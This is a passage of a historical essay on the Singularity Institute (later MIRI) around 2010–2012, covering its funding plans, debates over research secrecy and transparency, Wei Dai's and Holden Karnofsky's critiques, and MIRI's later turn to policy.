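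When asked what he would do with $100 million, Muehlhauser said he would first hire people to work out how to spend it. His best guess was that the institute would make its case in person to the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and pay those it convinced to work full-time in one building. It would also hire research administrators like Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Yudkowsky had made fun of the Manhattan Project as a model, but both men thought a few exceptional people mattered more than a large workforce.

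Muehlhauser's budget figures in January were smaller. Ten top researchers on academic salaries for a decade would cost tens of millions of dollars. Assuming $150,000 a year each, salaries alone would come to $15 million. The institute would be competing for them with hedge funds, Google and the National Security Agency, and the researchers would need secure funding before they risked their careers on the problem. Building up to that point through conferences, LessWrong and early papers would cost between $500,000 and $3 million a year.

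The institute was therefore putting most of its effort into building a movement. Muehlhauser thought that three researchers could achieve more by enabling 20 others to work on the problem than by doing the research alone.

Muehlhauser argued that rationality training mattered because nobody could rehearse an intelligence explosion, so people had to reason well enough to get it right without experiments to correct their mistakes. The training also brought in supporters. Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Muehlhauser had not expected to achieve much, accounted for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the institute's summer 2011 fundraiser.

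But many people did not see the connection with AI. The institute planned to move most of this work to a separate organization so that people could support either one, and Yudkowsky would then return to AI full-time. The new organization opened in 2012 as the Center for Applied Rationality.

JoshuaZ had asked what would make the institute rethink its purpose. Muehlhauser gave three possibilities. Evidence might show that AI was far off and catastrophic bioterrorism only a decade or two away. Other organizations might do the institute's work better, in which case the institute should close and pass its staff and donors on to them. Or a movement such as Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give effectively, might recruit so well that the institute could leave outreach to it and keep only a core research team.

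He also told Wei Dai that the institute did not rely entirely on building a Friendly AI. Both the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, had worked on other routes to a good outcome, such as influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Most of this work was unpublished, and he said little about its results.

### If AGI were ten years away

XiXiDu asked what the institute would do if it learned that AGI was at most ten years away. Muehlhauser said it would depend on who else knew.

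If the institute and its supporters were the only ones with persuasive evidence, the institute might not publicize it. It would instead go to individual donors and try to speed up Friendly AI research without alerting dozens of rivals. That would leave most people ignorant of a danger to their lives so that a small group could get ahead, though it would not be the lying that Yudkowsky had ruled out.

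If the public knew, money and recruits would be easier to find, but there might soon be hundreds of well-funded AGI programmes, and outracing them all would be much harder. The institute would then try to develop methods that worked, though less well, on systems not designed to be Friendly from the start, spread them widely, and hope that the winning project used them. Muehlhauser called this a "much hairier situation". This plan is fairly close to what alignment researchers do now when they try to make other people's neural networks safer.

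### Wei Dai's two challenges

In the comments on *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (lukeprog, 2011), Wei Dai pressed Shulman on two parts of the plan, the first of which was recruitment. LessWrong was supposed to help find people for the work, but it had not yet produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher. Dai thanked Shulman for his reply but said it had not answered his questions directly. He inferred from it that things were going roughly as the institute had expected.

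The plan needed only about nine people, so even one recruit would have been real progress, and the lack of any was a serious gap. LessWrong had brought in money, volunteers and Muehlhauser, who soon moved from research to management. Dai, whose progress Yudkowsky had praised, was still an outsider.

Dai's second challenge was to say how talented a team would have to be before its attempt to build a Friendly AI did more good than harm. This was harder to address by recruiting more people. A team might accidentally create a dangerous AI while experimenting, make a philosophical, theoretical or programming error in what it believed was a finished Friendly AI, leak advances to others, or start an arms race. Dai feared that if the institute ever got plenty of money and some competent researchers, it would go ahead without properly weighing these risks. He was not convinced that even a world-class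 team would do more good than harm.

Shulman doubted that scientific talent was the right measure, since more talented people were more likely to achieve both good and bad outcomes. He put more weight on how rationally the team formed its beliefs, on the organization's culture, and on the members' motives, which might call for background checks. He also thought the team should find out whether a robust theory of Friendly AI was feasible before writing any code, and should begin with the problems whose solutions would help least with building AGI in general.

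Dai responded with a chart of a team's ability against the possible outcomes. On the chart, the chance of disaster can at first rise as the team's ability increases. This can happen because the chance of disaster is the chance that the team finishes an AGI multiplied by the chance that the AGI is not Friendly.

| Team | Finishes an AGI | Finished AGI is Friendly | Good outcome | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
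| Weak | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Competent | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| Exceptional | 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |

The weak team is nearly harmless because it gets nowhere. The competent team is the most dangerous, so donors who turn a weak team into a competent one make matters worse unless someone else is about to build something more dangerous anyway. Yudkowsky's best reply is that he did expect this. But the case for the small team then depends on when rivals would succeed, which he would not estimate.

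Shulman's precautions could move a team towards the last row, but only if the team could tell which row it was in. Dai's comparison with failed security proofs in cryptography casts serious doubt on whether it could. Cryptographers publish their designs, and strangers compete to break them. Nine people who kept their work secret to guard against defectors would give up most of that checking. LessWrong readers gave the cryptography comment 39 points and the comment with the chart 31, compared with 33 for Muehlhauser's post.

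### Who builds AI now

The institute never reached the dangerous middle of Dai's chart, because other people built the powerful systems. In late 2026 the leading developers are large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Yudkowsky was right to put commercial developers first but wrong to dismiss computing power, which these companies use on an enormous scale. None of them waited for the kind of theory he thought essential.

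GiveWell (2011) recorded a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who put the chance of a very rapid takeoff by AI this century in double digits. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, raised the possibility that Google, Facebook or a similar company would come up with something over the next few years. That would have left a small team working in a basement little chance of building AI first.

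Yudkowsky's fear that knowledge would spread to careless builders does not depend on a small team being able to build AI in a basement, and MIRI still holds a version of it. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, having concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments agreed to stop the race. When Muehlhauser listed reasons for changing course in 2011, this was not among them. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took the case to general readers in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had once hoped that nine people could build such an AI safely, but he was now asking that nobody build it. He had also once said "screw it" about being quoted out of context, and he now needed to persuade the public.

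## Transparency and readers' trust

Yudkowsky told readers in the first session that most of the real progress he and Herreshoff had made was "things I'd rather not talk about". In Curiousepic's *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he names Timeless Decision Theory, which he had already posted to LessWrong, as the main exception. He didn't say why the rest had to stay private, so readers tried to work out the reason.

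One reader wondered whether Yudkowsky was afraid that someone would steal his work. The reader thought this would be an odd worry for an altruist, since anyone who used the work to finish a Friendly AI first would still have saved the world. The reader acknowledged that the ideas could perhaps help someone build a dangerous AI, but thought that the people most likely to search Yudkowsky's work for ideas already took the danger seriously, and that it would be good to give them an advantage over everyone else. Another commenter replied that a Friendly AI is a kind of AGI, and that most of the problem of building one is building AGI.

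Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, took a similar view in the second session. He said nobody would want terrorists to have instructions for making a deadly airborne virus, and that a textbook on Friendly AI should leave out how to build highly dangerous systems for the same reason.

### Secrecy or nothing to show

In the comments on Muehlhauser's video, someone predicted that the institute would consider most of its progress too dangerous to release. bryjnar, who had asked where the institute's solutions were, replied that it needed people to take it seriously to attract money and researchers, but could not show them the work that might persuade them. Outsiders could not tell whether it was hiding good research or had none. bryjnar added that any organization seriously trying to build a Friendly AI might have to be secretive and accept a bad public image.

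The institute replied that if most of the research were too dangerous to publish, it would not be writing a public document on the open problems. Another commenter thought that research on how to express human preferences in a form a computer could use was especially safe to release. A third suggested that the institute could publish rigorous work on subjects where publishing did no harm, as evidence that its private work was rigorous too.

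The third suggestion is the best answer to bryjnar. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that the institute is doing good secret research, and thinks that in a given year it would publish something rigorous on a safe subject with 80% probability if it is doing such research and 20% if it isn't. A year without such a publication should then lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why the institute should not publish nothing, even if it has a good reason to keep some work secret.

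One commenter doubted that Yudkowsky would consider enough of the work safe to share. Yudkowsky had treated certain thought experiments in game theory and decision theory as risky, and the commenter could not think of anything safer that would still let outsiders judge his progress.

The institute also withheld information about its rationality camps. It had run two in 2011, and a reader complained that it had published no statistics to support its claims of success. According to the reader, the institute met each proposed solution with a new excuse. It said it had no time, and when people suggested using a volunteer, it said the data were private. When they suggested removing the names, it said that was too much work. This complaint is more damaging than the one about secret research because the statistics could not have helped anyone build an AI, so the institute could not claim that publishing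 them was dangerous.

### The strategic plan

Muehlhauser began trying to make the institute more open before he ran it. As an intern, he spent over 100 hours on its first strategic plan, and other people spent dozens more hours. "Transparency is a lot of work!" he wrote. MIRI's announcement of the plan, now titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), described it as part of an overall effort to increase transparency.

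The plan itself, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), is mostly about research, recruitment and fundraising. Its promises about openness draw on guidelines from Charity Navigator, which rates American charities. The institute said it would:

- publish its Form 990s, the financial returns that American charities file with the tax authorities;
- list its board members online and expand the board to five independent members;
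- have an independent accountant audit its accounts, and publish the results;
- publish its policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, record-keeping, privacy and senior staff pay;
- give all staff job descriptions and goals with dates, and have them keep work logs that the board and executives could read.

These measures would help a donor check how the institute handled money and supervised its staff, but they would not help anyone judge its unpublished research. The plan sets no deadlines for the individual promises, although it names better organization as a priority for 2011–2012.

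In the comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a reader who had given $500 in January said they had not planned to give again that summer, especially after reading some disappointing interviews with GiveWell. The plan's promises of transparency, efficiency and outreach persuaded the reader to give another $500. Another reader asked whether the plan to publish open problems meant that Yudkowsky had changed his mind about doing research in public. The reply was that he had never wanted all of it to be secret.

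A third reader advised the institute to debate its strongest critics in public, starting with Karnofsky. The institute replied that it was planning papers to address many objections, but did not want to get sidetracked answering every critic.

Muehlhauser offered other kinds of openness, including the question sessions, tax filings, monthly progress reports and a planned annual report. In January 2012 he said his biggest concern was how little donors could see for their money. They saw a few papers a year, some web pages and blog posts, a couple of camps, and the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. He thought this was "not good enough", but he thought much of the work they could not see was valuable.

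### Questions the video left out

Several readers had asked for more than progress reports, and Muehlhauser did not answer them on video. The user orthonormal asked how the institute would make itself "transparently trustworthy", because donors had to know that people who meant to build a Friendly AI were competent and completely committed to their altruistic goals. orthonormal wanted to hear about structural safeguards, not an argument that selfishness would be silly with so much at stake. That argument works only for someone who already accepts the institute's assumptions, and orthonormal was also asking whether the institute was being truthful about those assumptions.

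The plan's promises of independent board members and a whistleblower policy were the most relevant, because they would give people outside the leadership some power to object. They would not prove that anyone's motives were good, which would probably require letting outsiders watch the research closely.

XiXiDu worried about the opposite danger, and asked what the institute did to stop key insights from leaking through espionage or carelessness. Satisfying both readers would have been difficult, since anyone close enough to the research to report its misuse could also leak it. Another reader's main complaint about the institute was its secrecy. The reader pointed out that people building a superintelligence for bad ends would also have to say "trust us".

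Wei Dai asked whether there was any reason not to publish the minutes of board meetings. Shulman worried that people would discuss important subjects less accurately if they had to think about how a varied outside audience would take their words. He preferred other forms of openness, such as more frequent reports, financial information and question sessions. One commenter thought the minutes would be "a work of fiction" because the board would make its real decisions in informal conversations beforehand.

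Muehlhauser objected to the time that publishing the minutes would take. He said many decisions would look arbitrary and attract criticism if the institute published them without its reasoning, and explaining each one would be a lot of work. Wei Dai asked whether the board didn't already discuss the arguments at its meetings. He cared more about the institute's strategic reasoning than about the minutes, and was happy for the institute to explain it another way.

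Wei Dai then reminded Muehlhauser that Yudkowsky had once resisted publishing Timeless Decision Theory on the grounds that it would take a long series of posts to explain. When LessWrong did discuss decision theory, it made significant progress and attracted a group of interested people, some of whom became the institute's research associates. Wei Dai thought the same could happen with strategy. The institute could explain its ideas as it would to researchers such as Bostrom, and readers who understood could help those who did not.

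Wei Dai made the stronger argument in this exchange. Shulman's worry is a good reason not to publish minutes, but a much weaker reason not to publish a considered account of the strategy. The discussion continued into March 2012, when Anna Salamon admitted that some of the institute's past excuses had been rationalizations.

### Congratulations, donations and a missing "the"

Much of the response to Muehlhauser was friendly. Readers congratulated him on his appointment and thanked him for his openness, and several emailed to offer help with research. But one reader who praised Muehlhauser's clear communication still did not want to donate, because the research problems he had listed seemed too vague for even the best researchers to make progress on.

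The longest argument under the video was about grammar. Muehlhauser and his colleagues had been saying "at Singularity Institute", without "the". A reader called komponisto thought this made the institute sound like a "fly-by-night commercial outfit", and considered it two-to-one evidence that the institute was a scam. Evidence of that strength would raise a 1% estimate of the chance of a scam to only about 2%.

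Gwern accused komponisto of pedantry and of presenting a personal dislike as statistics. He asked for a grammar authority that supported the complaint. Muehlhauser doubted that leaving out "the" bothered most people, and noted that Facebook had dropped its "The". komponisto replied that comparable institutes kept theirs, and felt that the institute had ignored the same criticism before.

Muehlhauser said he had missed the earlier comments because he skipped most comments on LessWrong to leave time for other work. After reading them, he agreed with komponisto and said he would try to use "the" with the full name but not with "SI". One reader gave $50 to reward him for changing his mind so quickly.

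komponisto had cited votes as evidence that other readers agreed. Gwern answered that the people reading an obscure argument under a video were not a random sample of LessWrong, and that komponisto's original comment had already fallen from a score of 10 or 15 to 7. A score also hides the number of people behind it, because 15 votes in favour and none against give the same total as 60 in favour and 45 against. The votes can show which comments appealed to the people who read them and voted, but not how many readers trusted the institute.

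Even survey results were easy to misread. Someone cited a survey as showing that only 16.5% of people who knew LessWrong considered unfriendly AI the most worrying existential risk. Another reader explained that the survey had asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100. This reader had answered "an engineered pandemic", despite thinking that AI was the most likely cause of extinction in the long run.

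### Karnofsky's critique

On its blog, GiveWell (2010) had already published Karnofsky's view that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, along with a promise to explain his reasons more fully later. He did so on 11 May 2012, in the critique that Muehlhauser had responded to in draft. He advised people not to donate and made three main objections to the institute's case for its work.

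His first objection was that a supposedly Friendly AI would still be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal argument for its design and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He admitted he had no tight argument for this, but quoted Wei Dai's comment about failed security proofs in cryptography as an example of what worried him.

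Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, but doesn't make anyone take it. He called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the action it chooses. He thought a very capable AI could also work as a tool and help people design a safe agent. He had found practically nothing about this idea in the institute's public writing.

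He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant, because AI would develop in ways nobody had foreseen.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the institute as an organization. He thought the strategic plan and monthly updates had made it more transparent, but they contained no clear measures of its success. Its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. He also saw no good evidence for its staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational. As far as he knew, neither of its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had publicly endorsed its specific views.

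In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for that year. Karnofsky considered a loss of that size a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of what happened. In the November 2011 question thread, the institute had said only that it had recovered some of the money and had a court date in January 2012 concerning most of it.

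### How the institute replied

Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) submitted three pieces totalling 13,940 words: the reply itself, a long comment on recent improvements to the organization, and Yudkowsky's answer about tool AI. The institute argued that tool AI had its own dangers, and that comparing designs was part of Friendly AI researchers' work.

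Some readers found the main reply unsatisfying. One compared Karnofsky's critique to an intriguing short story and Muehlhauser's reply to a dry paper that kept referring to information elsewhere, such as in conversations, people's heads or unwritten articles. In December 2011, bryjnar had made much the same complaint.

The comments contained a better account of the theft. An insider recalled that the board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting it, but reported it anyway because it did not want a secret that someone could expose and thought it owed donors honesty. The insider had also read that people who embezzle from charities often steal from several before one reports the crime. Muehlhauser said he knew of another charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody. These comments are a good defence of how the institute behaved after the theft, but they do not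 answer Karnofsky's criticism of the controls that had failed to prevent it.

More than ten months after the strategic plan, the institute's accounts were still unaudited. One reader had a friend studying accounting who said he would never donate to an organization without an outside audit. Muehlhauser answered that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns and that he was hiring a bookkeeper to get the books ready for an audit. Donors could earmark money for the audit. Yudkowsky added that the institute had recently passed an audit by the tax authorities.

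One commenter wondered whether the institute was wise to explain so much to its supporters. Doing so might persuade them that it used money well. But the commenter suggested that people mostly donate because they feel warmly towards a charity, and that every additional statement gives them something else to disagree with. Someone replied that the institute could not exploit its donors' irrationality while trying to make people more rational.

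### Later disclosure

Some of the most specific information about the institute came from its conversations with outsiders. GiveWell (2011) published interview notes that listed salaries of about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar and $36,000 for Salamon. After the institute became MIRI, Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) recorded Karnofsky asking Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky who was doing what. Yudkowsky's next job was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. By then MIRI had replaced the 2011 plan with new priorities.

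*Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky asking Karnofsky questions instead of answering them. Yudkowsky did not know of anything substantial that Karnofsky had said in public about existential risk, and Muehlhauser had guessed Karnofsky's views wrongly. The three men were still talking in public almost two years after the critique.

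In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep new research results private unless it decided to publish them. Outsiders were back in the position bryjnar had described, unable to tell good hidden work from a lack of progress. The problem became less pressing when MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024. Readers of the 2025 book can judge its argument without trusting that MIRI has better work it cannot show them.
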